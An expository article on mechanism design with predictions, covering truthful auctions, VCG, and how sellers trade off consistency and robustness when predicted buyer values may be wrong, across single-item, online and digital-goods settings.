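# Mechanism design with predictions: what correct and mistaken information about buyers does to truthful revenue

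## Private values, truthful mechanisms and predictions

Mechanism design is the branch of economics and computer science that studies how to write rules for people who know things the rule-maker doesn't and will use that knowledge to their own advantage. In an auction, the standard example, each buyer knows what the item is worth to her, but the seller does not. In mechanism design with predictions, a field that took shape around 2022, the seller also has a guess about the buyers, which may be wrong. The guess may come from a statistical model, an expert, old bids or instinct. Researchers study how much a seller can gain from a good guess, and lose from a bad one, while keeping honest bidding the best choice for every buyer.

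### Types and honest bids

A mechanism applies two rules to buyers' reports, which are usually bids. The allocation rule determines the outcome, meaning who gets what, and the payment rule determines how much each buyer pays. A buyer's private information is called her type. With a single item for sale, her type is one number, her value, which is the most she would be willing to pay. With several items, her type lists her value for every possible outcome. A buyer who receives something worth *v* to her and pays *p* gains *v* − *p*, and a buyer who receives nothing and pays nothing gains zero.

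If the winner of an auction pays her own bid, a buyer who values the item at 10 gains nothing by bidding 10. She therefore bids less, and how much less depends on what she thinks her rivals will do. A second-price auction removes the need to guess what rivals will do. The lecture notes *CS269I* state the version with a reserve price *r*, a minimum that the seller sets in advance. The highest bidder wins if her bid is at least *r*, and she pays the second-highest bid or *r*, whichever is larger. If the reserve is 5 and two buyers bid their true values of 10 and 6, the first buyer wins and pays 6. If the second buyer's value were only 3, the first would pay 5.

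A buyer in this auction can do no better than bid her true value. Her rivals' bids and the reserve *r* fix a number *B*, the larger of *r* and the highest rival bid, which Xu and Lu (2022) call her threshold bid in *Mechanism Design with Predictions*. If she bids above *B*, she gets the item and pays *B*; if she bids below it, she gets nothing. Her bid determines whether she buys at *B* but doesn't change *B*. When her value is above *B*, she wants to buy at that price, and an honest bid wins. When her value is below *B*, she can win only by overbidding and paying more than the item is worth to her.

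The auction has two properties that every mechanism in this field must keep. It is incentive compatible, or truthful, meaning that no buyer can gain by misreporting her type, whatever the others report. It is also individually rational, meaning that a truthful buyer never ends up worse off than if she had stayed away. *Optimal Auction Design* (Myerson, 1981) shows how truthfulness constrains the seller of a single item. A buyer's chance of winning must never fall when she raises her bid, and the rule for choosing the winner almost entirely determines the payments. By the revelation principle, the seller loses nothing by asking buyers directly for their types. Given any auction game and an equilibrium of it, the seller could instead collect the types and play each buyer's equilibrium strategy on her behalf, with the same result.

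### VCG and its missing revenue

The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism, or VCG, extends the second-price idea to any number of items and outcomes. Write $\theta_i[\alpha]$ for the value that buyer *i* puts on outcome $\alpha$, and $w(\theta)$ for the largest total value, or welfare, that any outcome gives the buyers together. The outcome that reaches this maximum is the efficient allocation $\alpha^*$. VCG picks $\alpha^*$ and charges buyer *i*

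$$p_i = w(0,\theta_{-i}) - \sum_{j\neq i}\theta_j[\alpha^*].$$

The first term is the welfare the other buyers could reach if buyer *i* valued nothing, and the second is the welfare they get when she takes part. She pays the loss her presence causes them. With one item and no reserve, this is again the second-price auction, because the runner-up would have had the item without the winner.

Balcan, Prasad and Sandholm (2023), in *Bicriteria Multidimensional Mechanism Design with Side Information*, write the VCG payment of buyer *i* as her full value for what she receives minus a discount of $w(\theta) - w(0,\theta_{-i})$, the welfare she adds by taking part. The discount is her information rent, the part of her value she keeps because the seller does not know her type. Since no individually rational mechanism can charge a buyer more than her value, the maximum welfare $w(\theta)$, or OPT,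 is also a ceiling on revenue. VCG revenue can be arbitrarily far below OPT. Suppose a seller has a painting and a boat, one buyer wants only the painting, another wants only the boat, and each would pay 1,000. Neither buyer reduces what the other can get, so VCG charges them nothing, while OPT is 2,000. With one item and two buyers who value it at 1,000 and 1, VCG raises 1, while OPT is 1,000.

### Two older answers

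A seller can do better by assuming a prior, a probability distribution from which the buyers' values are drawn. Myerson's 1981 paper is the classic treatment. If there is one buyer, whose value is below the price *p* with probability *F*(*p*), the expected revenue is *p*(1 − *F*(*p*)), and the price that maximises it is called the monopoly price. If her value is uniform between 0 and 1, the expected revenue is *p*(1 − *p*), which is highest at a price of ½, where it equals ¼. With a single buyer and a known prior, no mechanism has a higher expected revenue than a take-it-or-leave-it offer at the monopoly price, as Tang, Tao and Wang (2026) recall in *Optimal Pricing with Unreliable Signals*.

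With two such buyers, a second-price auction without a reserve earns 1/3 on average, the expected value of the smaller bid. In *Optimal Auctions*, Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham calculate the revenue with a reserve *r* from three cases. Both bids fall below *r* with probability *r*², and there is no sale. Exactly one bid clears the reserve with probability 2*r*(1 − *r*), and the item sells at *r*. Otherwise both bids clear it, and the item sells at the lower bid, which averages *r* + (1 − *r*)/3. Expected revenue is therefore 1/3 + *r*² − 4*r*³/3. It is largest at *r* = ½, the same monopoly price as before, where it equals 5/12.

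When the buyers' distributions differ, the best auction may not sell to the buyer with the highest value. In the simplest case, Myerson's auction ranks buyers by an adjusted value, *t* − (1 − *F*(*t*))/*f*(*t*), where *t* is the reported value and *f* is the density of the prior. Suppose the first buyer's value is uniform on 0 to 1 and the second's is uniform on 0 to 2. Their adjusted values are 2*t* − 1 and 2*t* − 2, so a first buyer with value 0.8 beats a second buyer with value 1.1. The seller gives up some sales to the second buyer, who is likely to have the higher value, in order to raise the bid she needs to win.

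All of this depends on having the right prior, and much less is known about selling more than one item. In September 2026, *Auctions with Price Predictions* (Prasad, Sun and colleagues, 2026) still listed the revenue-optimal sale of two items to several bidders as an open problem.

The other answer is to assume nothing about where values come from and to guarantee some fraction of a benchmark on every possible set of values. The obvious benchmark is the highest value among the buyers, but a seller who does not randomise can guarantee almost none of it when the range of possible values is wide. Caragiannis and Kalantzis (2024), in *Randomized learning-augmented auctions with revenue guarantees*, give a short argument for this. Suppose values can lie anywhere between 1 and *H*, and two buyers each have value 1. To earn anything, the seller must let one of them win at a price of at most 1. If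 that buyer's value rises to *H* and the other's stays at 1, truthfulness forces the seller to sell to her at the same price, so revenue is at most 1 when the benchmark is *H*.

Randomising raises the guarantee considerably. Suppose *H* is 1,024 and the seller runs a second-price auction with a reserve picked at random from the eleven powers of two between 1 and 1,024. One of those reserves is always more than half the highest value without exceeding it, so the seller earns at least 1/22 of the highest value on average, against 1/1,024 without randomising. Using a weaker benchmark also raises the guarantee. For goods in unlimited supply, such as software licences, researchers commonly compare revenue with the most the seller could earn by charging everyone a single price at which at least two buyers buy. Truthful auctions can guarantee about 0.41 of that for any values, according to the figures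 Prasad and colleagues report. These guarantees are respectable, but a seller who has a fairly good idea of what the buyers will pay would find them very low.

### Where a prediction can enter

A prediction, or side information, is whatever the seller learns about a buyer's type before using her bid. It can be a single number, a recommended price, a probability distribution, or a set of types that supposedly contains hers. Tang and colleagues have in mind a language model that has read a buyer's chat history. Such a model may estimate her value accurately or may hallucinate a confident but unfounded figure, and the seller can't tell which.

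The argument that lets a seller use such a thing safely is the one about *B* over again. Suppose the seller works out a price for buyer *i* from the prediction and from the other buyers' bids, without looking at her own bid, and sells to her if her bid reaches the price. She faces a fixed offer. An honest bid accepts the offer exactly when it is worth accepting, and no lie changes its terms. Nothing in this reasoning requires the prediction to be true. A wildly wrong prediction produces a silly price, and she still has no reason to misreport. *Competitive Auctions with Imperfect Predictions* (2023) notes that for digital goods the converse holds too: every truthful mechanism amounts to bid-independent pricing. (When there is only one item to sell, the seller must also keep the prices high enough that two buyers never both qualify, which the second-price auction does by charging at least the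 highest rival bid.)

A prediction about a buyer must be independent of her own current bid. Prasad and colleagues use one price for everybody, so their prediction can draw on historical data and public information but not on any current buyer's report. Balcan and colleagues make a separate prediction for each buyer, so each prediction can also draw on the other buyers' bids. In their example, a landowner auctions mineral rights without knowing what is in the ground. The bidders are mining firms that do know, so the landowner can use some of their bids to set an informed reserve price for another firm.

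The same reasoning carries over to many items. Replace the first term of the VCG payment with any quantity $h_i$ that depends on the prediction and on the others' reports but not on buyer *i*'s own:

$$p_i = h_i - \sum_{j\neq i}\theta_j[\alpha^*].$$

A truthful buyer then gains $w(\theta) - h_i$. Lying never increases her gain, because a lie can only change the outcome, and no outcome gives her and the other buyers more than $w(\theta)$ in total. Balcan and colleagues compute $h_i$ from the buyer's weakest type, the one that adds least to welfare among the types the seller's information allows.

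A false prediction can lose the sale or violate individual rationality. If $h_i$ is larger than $w(\theta)$, the formula charges the buyer more than her allocation is worth to her. The seller could enforce that payment, but an honest buyer would then be worse off for having taken part. Balcan and colleagues instead exclude her, so she receives nothing and pays nothing. This restores individual rationality and preserves truthfulness, but the seller loses her entire payment.

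### Nine and eleven

A small overestimate of a buyer's value therefore costs the seller far more than an equally small underestimate. Suppose a seller posts the predicted value as the price to a single buyer whose true value is 10. If the prediction is 9, she buys, and the seller earns 1 less than with a correct prediction. If the prediction is 11, she doesn't buy, and the seller loses the full 10.

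Error here is the predicted value minus the true value, so an overestimate is positive. Revenue is the buyer's value minus the size of the error when the error is zero or negative, and zero when the error is positive. If her value is 10, a prediction of 10.01 loses as much revenue as a prediction of 500. Balcan and colleagues find the same pattern for many items, where each buyer's payment falls in step with an underestimate and drops to zero with an overestimate.

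The natural response is to set the price below the prediction. Here is the same buyer when the seller posts either the full prediction or 80 per cent of it as the price.

| Prediction | Revenue at the full prediction | Revenue at 80 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8 | 6.4 |
| 9 | 9 | 7.2 |
| 10 | 10 | 8 |
| 11 | 0 | 8.8 |
| 12 | 0 | 9.6 |
| 13 | 0 | 0 |

The discount reduces revenue by 2 when the prediction is exactly right, but it prevents a collapse in revenue for any overestimate up to 12.5. Above 12.5, revenue still collapses all at once.

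Three measures describe this trade-off. Consistency is the fraction of the benchmark the seller earns when the prediction is right. Robustness is the fraction the seller is guaranteed however wrong the prediction is. Error tolerance is how gradually revenue falls as the prediction moves away from the truth, though Xu and Lu measure it more narrowly, as the largest error at which the mechanism still performs well. With the buyer's value as the benchmark, the full price has consistency 1 but tolerates no overestimates, while the discounted price has consistency 0.8 and tolerates overestimates of up to 25 per cent. Both have robustness 0 if there is no limit on how far off the prediction may be.

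To get robustness above zero, the seller has to hedge against a worthless prediction. One crude hedge is to toss a coin, post the predicted value as the price on heads, and post a random power of two on tails, as in the earlier example with values between 1 and 1,024. The seller now earns, on average, at least half the buyer's value if the prediction is correct and at least 1/44 of it however wrong the prediction is. Posting the prediction more often raises the first fraction and lowers the second. Much of the research in this field is about finding the best possible tradeoff for different selling problems.

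Comparing results across papers requires care because conventions differ. Xu and Lu divide the benchmark by the revenue, so their ratio of 4 corresponds to ¼ in Caragiannis and Kalantzis. Benchmarks also differ, sometimes within the analysis of a single mechanism. Prasad and colleagues measure consistency against the best revenue from any single price, but robustness against the best revenue from a single price at which at least two buyers purchase. They use the weaker benchmark for robustness because no truthful auction can guarantee a fixed share of the stronger one when the prediction may be wrong.

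### From caching to auctions

The framework came from problems in which nobody lies. *Competitive caching with machine learned advice* (Lykouris and Vassilvitskii, 2018) studies a computer with a small fast memory that must keep discarding stored items to make room for new ones. If all future requests were known, the best choice would be to discard the item whose next request is furthest away. The paper supposes that a machine-learned predictor estimates those times, and shows that following the predictions without limits can work very badly. In one example, the memory has room for two items and the predictor wrongly indicates that item *a* will be requested again soon. The computer keeps *a* while requests alternate between *b* and *c*, so it has to fetch every one of them from slow storage. The paper's own algorithm limits its use of the predictions. It makes at most about twice the minimum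 number of fetches when the predictions are perfect, and when they are terrible it stays within a constant factor of the best that any algorithm without predictions can guarantee.

They coined "consistent" in its present sense, but they used "robust" to mean that performance worsens slowly as the error grows, which is close to what "error tolerance" means now. The worst-case meaning of robustness comes from *Improving Online Algorithms via ML Predictions* (Kumar, Purohit and Svitkina, 2024), a corrected version of a 2018 conference paper. One of its problems concerns a skier who must choose between renting skis daily and buying them without knowing how many days she will ski. With no forecast, the best fixed rule costs at most twice as much as the best choice in hindsight. A rule that relies moderately on a forecast costs at most 1.5 times as much as that choice if the forecast is right and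 at most 3 times as much if it is wrong.

According to Kumar and colleagues, a 2017 paper by Medina and Vassilvitskii on setting reserve prices with a bid predictor in a sense started research on algorithms with predictions. But that paper gave no guarantee for bad predictions, as Agrawal, Balkanski and colleagues (2022) point out in *Learning-Augmented Mechanism Design*. *Knowing Who, Not How Much* (2026) dates mechanism design with predictions to two 2022 papers, one by Agrawal and colleagues and one by Xu and Lu. Agrawal and colleagues studied where to build a facility when each person may lie about where she would like it. Here the missing information is something people know and may hide, whereas in caching it was the future. When the locations lie along a line and the aim is to keep the longest trip short, one predicted location is enough to reach the optimum if the prediction is right,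 and the worst case remains twice the optimum, as it is without a prediction. Xu and Lu studied four problems, including revenue from selling a single item, which concerns a seller most directly.

They also identified why moving from caching to auctions is hard. An algorithm that faces no strategic behaviour can follow the prediction until it looks wrong and then switch to a safe method. If a seller does the same, buyers can gain by lying. Suppose the prediction for the first buyer is 11, and the seller plans to charge her 11 if she bids at least that much and otherwise to run an ordinary second-price auction. She values the item at 12, and her only rival values it at 3. If she bids honestly, she wins the item for 11 and gains 1. If she bids 10, the prediction looks too high, so the seller runs the second-price auction and she wins the item for 3, gaining 9.

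The seller can remove the first buyer's reason to pretend her value is 10 by excluding her permanently once she bids below 11 and selling to whoever remains. But if her value really is 10, the item goes to the rival who values it at 3. The rival then faces no other bidder and, without a reserve price, pays nothing.

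## One item and a predicted value for each bidder

The seller who predicted 11 for a buyer who valued the item at 10 lost almost all the revenue because the buyer had to bid the full prediction to stay in the auction. Xu and Lu set a lower minimum bid, which here is 11 divided by 1.25, or 8.8. The buyer meets it, beats the rival who values the item at 3, and pays 8.8. A larger overestimate can still exclude her, so their auction also tries to get a decent price from the remaining bidders.

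In Xu and Lu's setting, the seller has one item and a predicted value for each bidder, and every true value lies between 1 and some upper limit *H*. The predictions may be wrong in any way, whereas in *Randomly Wrong Signals* (2025), for example, they go wrong at random. Xu and Lu measure error as a ratio, not as a difference. If a bidder's value is 10, predictions of 20 and 5 both have an error of 2, so overestimates and underestimates are treated alike. The error of a set of predictions, η, is the largest such ratio for any bidder, and η = 1 means that every prediction is right. The benchmark is the highest true value among the bidders.

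### A bar for each bidder

The seller first picks a discount factor γ of at least 1. A factor of 1.25 means posting 80 per cent of the prediction. With three or more bidders, the auction then has four steps.

1. Rank the bidders by predicted value, and give each a bar, or personal reserve price, of 1. Any bid meets a bar of 1.
2. Raise the first bidder's bar to the top prediction divided by γ.
3. Check whether any prediction lies below the top prediction divided by γ². If so, raise the bar to that level for every other bidder whose prediction reaches it. If not, leave the other bars at 1.
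4. Discard every bid below its bidder's bar. The highest remaining bidder wins and pays her own bar or the highest remaining rival bid, whichever is larger.

The bars depend only on the predictions, so no bidder can change her own bar by lying, and her payment is again a threshold she can't influence. At least one bar always stays at 1, so the item always sells for at least 1. Since no value exceeds *H*, the seller always gets at least 1/*H* of the highest value.

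Suppose γ is 2 and the predictions are 100, 40 and 2. The bars are then 50, 25 and 1. If all three predictions are right, the first bidder wins and pays 50. If she actually values the item at 45, she drops out, and the second bidder wins and pays 25. Without the raised bar from step 3, the second bidder would pay only 2.

As long as η is at most γ, the seller earns at least 1/(γη) of the highest value. The first bidder, who has the highest prediction, has a true value of at least that prediction divided by η, so she can meet her minimum price, which is the prediction divided by γ. The winner pays at least that price, because she either is the first bidder or had to outbid her. No bidder's true value can exceed the highest prediction multiplied by η, and the bound follows. With γ = 2, the seller is guaranteed half the highest value when the predictions are right and a quarter when the error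 η is exactly 2.

### The drop past the threshold

Once η exceeds γ, the first bidder may miss her bar, and revenue depends on the others. If all the predictions lie within a factor of γ² of the top one, the others' true values can't be too far below the highest, so at least two of them remain to bid against each other, and the seller still earns at least 1/(γ²η²) of the highest value. If some predictions are much lower, there may be no serious competition, and the guarantee can fall to γ²/(*H*η) or 1/*H*, whichever is larger. With *H* = 1,024 and γ = 2, the guarantee is 1/4 when the error is 2, about 1/512 when it is slightly more than 2, and 1/1,024 from an error of 4 onwards.

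Every deterministic truthful auction with consistency of at least 1/γ has this drop. Suppose two bidders have predicted values of *H* and 1, and the second prediction is right. If the auction sold to the first bidder when her value was below *H*/γ, she would pay less than *H*/γ. Because the auction is truthful, she would pay the same price if her value were *H*. Both predictions would then be right, but the seller would earn less than 1/γ of the highest value, which violates the consistency guarantee. So the auction can't sell to the first bidder when her value is below *H*/γ, and the second bidder pays at most 1. In the example with *H* = 1,024 and γ = 2, the seller earns at most 1 when the first bidder's value is 511.

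Past the threshold γ, no deterministic truthful auction with this consistency can guarantee more than η/*H*. Xu and Lu's auction achieves about that much just beyond γ if γ is small relative to *H*. Balcan and colleagues summarise the result as an error threshold after which the seller can count on only a 1/*H* fraction, and they smooth the drop by randomising when they sell several items.

A smaller discount for the first bidder would earn more when the prediction is right or too low, but would survive fewer overestimates. Xu and Lu show that this exchange doesn't pay when the error is equally likely to fall anywhere between 1 and γ. For any deterministic truthful auction with consistency 1/γ, there are predictions and values for which the highest value divided by the revenue averages at least γ(γ + 1)/2. Their own auction does no worse than that. With γ = 2 the average is 3. (The proof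 needs γ to be below the fourth root of 2*H*/3, or about 5.1 when *H* is 1,024.)

With only two bidders, excluding the first leaves the second with no competition. If the predictions are close together, Xu and Lu therefore keep the first bidder in with a handicap. She wins outright if she meets her bar, and otherwise her bid is divided by γ². Suppose γ is 1.25, the predictions are 11 and 8, and both bidders actually value the item at 8. The first misses her bar of 8.8, so the second wins and pays the first's reduced bid of 5.12. The first bidder can't gain by deliberately missing the bar, because her price is already the smaller of 8.8 and the bid she would need to win under the handicap.

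### A lottery over prices

Caragiannis and Kalantzis let the seller randomise the price, and need only a prediction of the highest value, û. They describe their auction by the probability that each bid wins, which is equivalent to drawing a random price and offering the item to the highest bidder at that price. The price is never below the highest rival bid, *b*, and its distribution depends only on *b*, û and *H*, so the highest bidder has no reason to misreport her value.

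Here *c* is consistency and ρ is robustness, both measured against the highest value. In this example, *H* is again 1,024, and the three bidders have predicted values of 100, 2 and 1. The last two predictions are right, but the first may be wrong. If the seller wants *c* = 1/2, the best possible ρ is about 0.095. When û is larger than *b*, the lottery is as follows.

| Price | Probability | In the example |
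|---|---|---|
| exactly *b* | ρ | 9% at a price of 2 |
| between *b* and û | ρ ln(û/*b*) | 37% between 2 and 100 |
| exactly û | *c* − ρ | 41% at a price of 100 |
| between *c*û/ρ and *H* | ρ ln(*H*ρ/(*c*û)) | 6% between 527 and 1,024 |
| no sale | whatever is left | 7% |

Within each range, the seller draws a price near *p* with probability proportional to 1/*p*. Higher prices are rarer by exactly enough that each extra unit of the bidder's value adds ρ to expected revenue. A bidder with value *t* between *b* and û pays ρ*t* on average. The extra probability at û raises this average to *c*û for a bidder whose value is exactly û. Above û the average stays at *c*û, which is more than ρ*t* until *t* reaches *c*û/ρ, so the seller doesn't need to put any probability on prices in that gap.

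Such an auction exists exactly when

$$c + \rho\,\ln\max\left\{\hat u,\ \frac{H\rho}{c}\right\} \le 1.$$

This holds among auctions that treat bidders alike and sell only to a highest bidder. The proof that nothing better is possible uses a single buyer. Let *r*(*t*) be the fraction of her value that the seller earns on average when her value is *t*. Truthfulness and individual rationality require the probability of a sale to be at least

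$$r(t) + \int_1^t \frac{r(z)}{z}\,dz.$$

Earning a share of every lower value therefore raises the probability with which a buyer with a higher value must receive the item. If *r* is at least ρ everywhere and at least *c* at the prediction, a buyer whose value equals the prediction must receive the item with probability at least *c* + ρ ln û, so this sum can be at most 1. A similar calculation at *H* gives the other term in the condition.

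The seller's guarantee now shrinks only with the logarithm of *H*. With *H* = 1,024 and *c* = 1/2, the seller is guaranteed 1/14 of the highest value whatever the prediction, compared with 1/44 for the coin toss in the previous section and 1/1,024 for any deterministic auction. If *H* were about a million, the guarantee would halve to about 1/28. Raising consistency to 0.9 reduces robustness to about 1/69 when the prediction is as high as *H*. With a prediction of 1,024 and a true value of 511, the case in which every deterministic auction fails, the lottery earns about 37 on average instead of 1.

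This lottery's revenue still drops sharply when the bidder's value is just below the prediction. In the example with a prediction of 100, a bidder who values the item at 100 pays 50 on average, but one who values it at 99 pays only 9.4, because she refuses the price of 100, which comes up 41 per cent of the time. Xu and Lu's auction with γ = 2 would still earn 50 from her. An auction designed only for the best consistency and robustness can therefore do badly when the prediction is nearly right.

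Caragiannis and Kalantzis deal with this by letting the guaranteed fraction vary with the error. The seller chooses a schedule *R*(η), which here depends only on the error in the highest value. It may fall as the error grows, but no faster than 1/η. An auction that meets the schedule exists exactly when

$$R(H/\hat u) + \int_1^{\hat u}\frac{R(z)}{z}\,dz + \int_1^{H/\hat u}\frac{R(z)}{z}\,dz \le 1.$$

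The first integral is the probability needed to cover overestimates, and the second is the probability needed to cover underestimates. Prasad and colleagues find a similar constraint for goods in unlimited supply, where consistency, robustness and error tolerance trade off against one another. One schedule that satisfies the condition is *R*(η) = 1/((π + 1)(1 + (ln η)²)). It guarantees about 24 per cent of the highest value when the prediction is right, 16 per cent when it is off by a factor of 2 and 3.8 per cent when it is off by a factor of 10.

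The table compares the three auctions when the first bidder's predicted value is 100 and the other two bidders value the item at 2 and 1. The lottery figures are averages.

| First bidder's true value | Xu and Lu, γ = 2 | Lottery with *c* = 1/2 | Lottery with the gradual schedule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1 | 3.8 | 5.3 |
| 49 | 1 | 4.6 | 7.8 |
| 50 | 50 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 99 | 50 | 9.4 | 23.9 |
| 100 | 50 | 50 | 24.1 |
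| 200 | 50 | 50 | 32.6 |
| 1,000 | 50 | 94.9 | 38.3 |

A seller who is confident that the prediction is within a factor of 2 should use the deterministic auction here. Neither lottery beats it when the first bidder's value is between 50 and 200, and the gradual one loses more than half the revenue when the prediction is right. The lotteries suit less confident sellers because, if the first bidder's value is 49 and just misses her bar, they earn 4.6 and 7.8 on average, while the deterministic auction earns 1. Their advantage shrinks as her value falls, and if it is only 10, both lotteries earn less than 1.

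The lottery with fixed *c* and ρ also requires the seller to know *H*, because *H* determines how far up to spread the prices. If a bidder's value turns out to be ten times the supposed limit, she pays no more than a bidder at the limit would, and the guaranteed fraction can fall to a tenth of ρ. Xu and Lu's auction never uses *H*, although its guarantee depends on it. Balcan and colleagues mention the need for an upper bound as a difference from their own mechanism. The gradual schedule above doesn't need one and works for values of any size. A seller who does know *H* can use a schedule that falls more slowly. With *H* = 1,024, one such schedule starts at about 19 per cent and still guarantees 5.9 per cent at an error of 10.

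### Bidders who arrive over time

Both auctions need all the bidders to be present at once, but someone selling a car or a theatre seat often deals with buyers who come and go. *Online Mechanism Design with Predictions* (Balkanski, Gkatzelis and colleagues, 2023) studies a seller of one item who knows the number of bidders, *n*, and has a prediction of the highest value among them. Each bidder's value, arrival time and departure time are private. She can announce her arrival late or give a false departure time, but she can't bid before she arrives. The bidders' values can be any numbers, but they are assigned to arrival slots at random. If no two visits overlap, this is the setting of the secretary problem, in which an employer interviews candidates in random order and must accept or reject each one on the spot.

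The Three-Phase auction counts departures. The seller chooses a number α between 0 and 1, and a larger α means more trust in the prediction.

1. Until a share (1 − α)/2 of the bidders have left, the seller sells nothing and only records values.
2. Until a further share α have left, the price is the prediction or the highest value among the departed bidders, whichever is larger.
3. For the rest, the price is the highest value among the departed bidders.

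With 100 bidders and α = 1/2, the phases cover 25, 50 and 25 departures. If a bidder in the first phase values the item above the prediction, the prediction is too low, and the seller uses the recorded value as the price in both later phases.

The auction's consistency, measured against the highest value, is α. When the prediction is right, only the bidder with the highest value will pay that much. With probability α, she leaves during the second phase and pays her full value.

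The mechanism's robustness is (1 − α²)/4, measured against the second-highest value. If the prediction is too high, nobody accepts it, and the item is still available in the third phase. The seller then earns the second-highest value if the second-highest bidder left in the first two phases and the highest bidder leaves in the third. For large *n*, the probability of this is (1 + α)/2 × (1 − α)/2 = (1 − α²)/4. If the prediction is too low, the seller earns at least the second-highest value if the second-highest bidder leaves in the first phase and the highest bidder leaves later, because the price then lies between their two values and only the highest bidder buys. The probability is the same because the first and third phases are equally long.

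Balkanski and colleagues measure consistency against the highest value, which a seller can earn when the prediction is right. They measure robustness against the second-highest value because robustness must hold even when the prediction is worthless, and no seller can then guarantee a fixed share of the highest value unless values are bounded. They treat the second-highest value, which a second-price auction earns, as the most a seller can guarantee without a prediction.

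So the Three-Phase auction's 3/16 at α = 1/2 isn't comparable with the lottery's 0.095. The 3/16 doesn't shrink as the range of values widens, but it may be a share of a very small amount. If the two highest values are 1,000 and 2, the auction guarantees less than 0.40, while the lottery in the example with a prediction of 100 earns about 95 on average.

The seller could also post the prediction as the price throughout with probability α, and otherwise run the auction with α = 0. That auction, an earlier one by Hajiaghayi, Kleinberg and Parkes, ignores the prediction and has robustness 1/4. Choosing between the two at random this way gives consistency α and robustness (1 − α)/4. The three-phase auction's robustness is 1 + α times as high, so at α = 1/2 it is 3/16 instead of 1/8.

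Truthful bidding is harder to ensure when bidders' visits overlap. Suppose the prediction is 100, the highest value among departed bidders is 60, and a bidder who values the item at 120 is present both before and after the price falls. If she accepts 100, she gains 20. If she pretends to value the item at 70, she may get it for 60 after the price falls and gain 60. The seller therefore works out what would have happened without her. If the item would still have been unsold after the price fell, and she would have won any tie then, she pays 60. Otherwise she pays 100, since waiting would have lost her the item. She receives it only at the departure time she reported, so a bidder who pretends to leave later than she really does gets the item too late to use it.

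As in the static auction, a slight overestimate spoils the second phase. Balkanski and colleagues use the same remedy, dividing the prediction by a discount factor γ before using it as a price. Here η is the error in the highest value alone. The seller earns at least α/(γη) of the highest value when η is at most γ, and always earns at least (1 − α²)/4 of the second-highest. With α = 1/2, γ = 1.25 and a 10 per cent error (η = 1.1), the first guarantee is about 36 per cent of the highest value. If η exceeds 1.25, only the second guarantee remains.

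The Three-Phase trade-off is the best possible, apart from terms that vanish as *n* grows, for auctions that either refuse each bidder or offer her a price taken from the prediction and the values already seen. The version with a discount is not one of these auctions. The limits for auctions in general are less clear, even without a prediction. A robustness of 1/4 is the best possible for auctions that never charge more than the highest value seen so far, but the only proven limit on all truthful auctions that Balkanski and colleagues cite is 2/3. They found it hard to rule out that an auction could charge more than any value it has seen and happen to be right. They conjecture that 1/4 is the limit for all truthful auctions.

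## Unlimited copies: predicting every value or predicting one price

A seller of software licences or pay-per-view films can make a copy for everyone at almost no cost, so buyers don't compete as they would for a single item. VCG earns nothing in this market, because no buyer takes a copy away from another. To keep bids truthful, the seller has to set each buyer's price without using that buyer's bid.

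Suppose five buyers want one copy each and value it at 10, 4, 4, 4 and 4. The values add up to 26, which is the most any seller could collect. A seller who charges everyone the same price does best at 4, where all five buy and revenue is 20. The usual symbol for this best uniform-price revenue is *F*:

$$F(v)=\max_{1\le k\le n} k\,v_{(k)}.$$

Here $v_{(k)}$ is the *k*-th highest of the *n* values, so it is the highest price at which *k* buyers buy. In the example, a price of 3.9 earns 19.5, but a price of 4.1 earns only 4.1 because the four buyers who value a copy at 4 don't buy.

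*F* can be well below the sum of the values. Suppose there are 100 buyers and each buyer's value is 100 divided by their rank, so the values run 100, 50, 33.3 and so on down to 1. Offering everyone any one of these values as the price earns 100, while the sum is about 519. Goldberg, Hartline and colleagues show in *Competitive Auctions* that the ratio of the sum to *F* grows no faster than the logarithm of the number of buyers.

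### What a seller can guarantee without a prediction

Goldberg and colleagues also prove that no truthful auction can guarantee a fixed share of *F*. If one buyer's value is far above all the others, *F* equals that value, and the seller has the same problem as with a single item. The share the seller can guarantee then shrinks towards zero as the range of possible values widens.

The difficulty arises only when the best price sells to a single buyer, so the standard benchmark leaves that case out:

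$$F^{(2)}(v)=\max_{2\le k\le n} k\,v_{(k)}.$$

In the example with five buyers, *F* and *F*⁽²⁾ are both 20. If the first buyer valued the copy at 100 instead of 10, *F* would be 100 and *F*⁽²⁾ would still be 20.

An auction that doesn't randomise can fall far short of even this benchmark. *Prior-free Mechanisms* (Hartline, 2016) gives an example with ten buyers who value a copy at 10 and ninety who value it at 1. The seller offers each buyer the price that would earn the most from the other 99. For a buyer who values a copy at 10, the others are nine buyers at 10 and ninety at 1, so the best price is 1. For a buyer who values it at 1, the others are ten buyers at 10 and 89 at 1, so the best price is 10, and she refuses it. The seller collects 10 in total, while *F*⁽²⁾ is 100.

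The best share of *F*⁽²⁾ that a randomised truthful auction can guarantee is 1/λₙ, where λₙ depends on the number of buyers. Goldberg and colleagues found the limit by imagining buyers whose values are random and exceed any number *x* above 1 with probability 1/*x*. A buyer accepts a price *p* with probability 1/*p*, so every price earns 1 from her on average, and no auction can collect more than 2 from two such buyers. With two buyers, *F*⁽²⁾ is twice the smaller value. The smaller value averages 2, so *F*⁽²⁾ averages 4. For some pair of values, then, the auction must earn no more than half of *F*⁽²⁾. The second-price auction always earns the smaller value, which is exactly half, so λ₂ is 2. For *n* buyers the same calculation gives

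$$\lambda_n = 1-\sum_{k=2}^{n}\left(-\frac1n\right)^{k-1}\frac{k}{k-1}\binom{n-1}{k-1}.$$

λₙ is 13/6 for three buyers and about 2.28 for five, and it approaches roughly 2.42 as the number of buyers grows. Chen, Gravin and Lu (2014) proved in *Optimal Competitive Auctions* that an auction reaching 1/λₙ of the benchmark exists for every *n*. With five buyers who value the copy at 10, 4, 4, 4 and 4, such an auction earns at least about 8.8 on average.

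The proof shows that suitable random prices exist but doesn't give them, and according to Hartline there is no known formula for four or more buyers. In practice, a seller might use random sampling instead. The seller splits the buyers into two groups by tossing coins, finds the best uniform price for each group and charges it to the other. *On Random Sampling Auctions for Digital Goods* (Alaei, Malekian and Srinivasan, 2013) proves that this earns at least 1/4.68 of *F*⁽²⁾, or about 21 per cent.

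### A predicted value for every buyer

In *Competitive Auctions with Imperfect Predictions*, Lu, Wan and Zhang give the seller a predicted value for each buyer and require a consistency of 1 against the sum of all the values. In the example, this means collecting the full 26 when the predictions are right. A seller who tosses a coin between posting the predictions and ignoring them could meet this requirement only by always posting them, which would leave no protection against bad predictions.

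The seller could instead check the predictions against the bids and stop using them if any bid differs. But then a buyer could gain by lying to make the predictions look wrong, like the buyer in the first section who bid 10 to get the item for 3. Lu, Wan and Zhang remove this incentive by checking only the predictions about the other buyers when they set each buyer's price.

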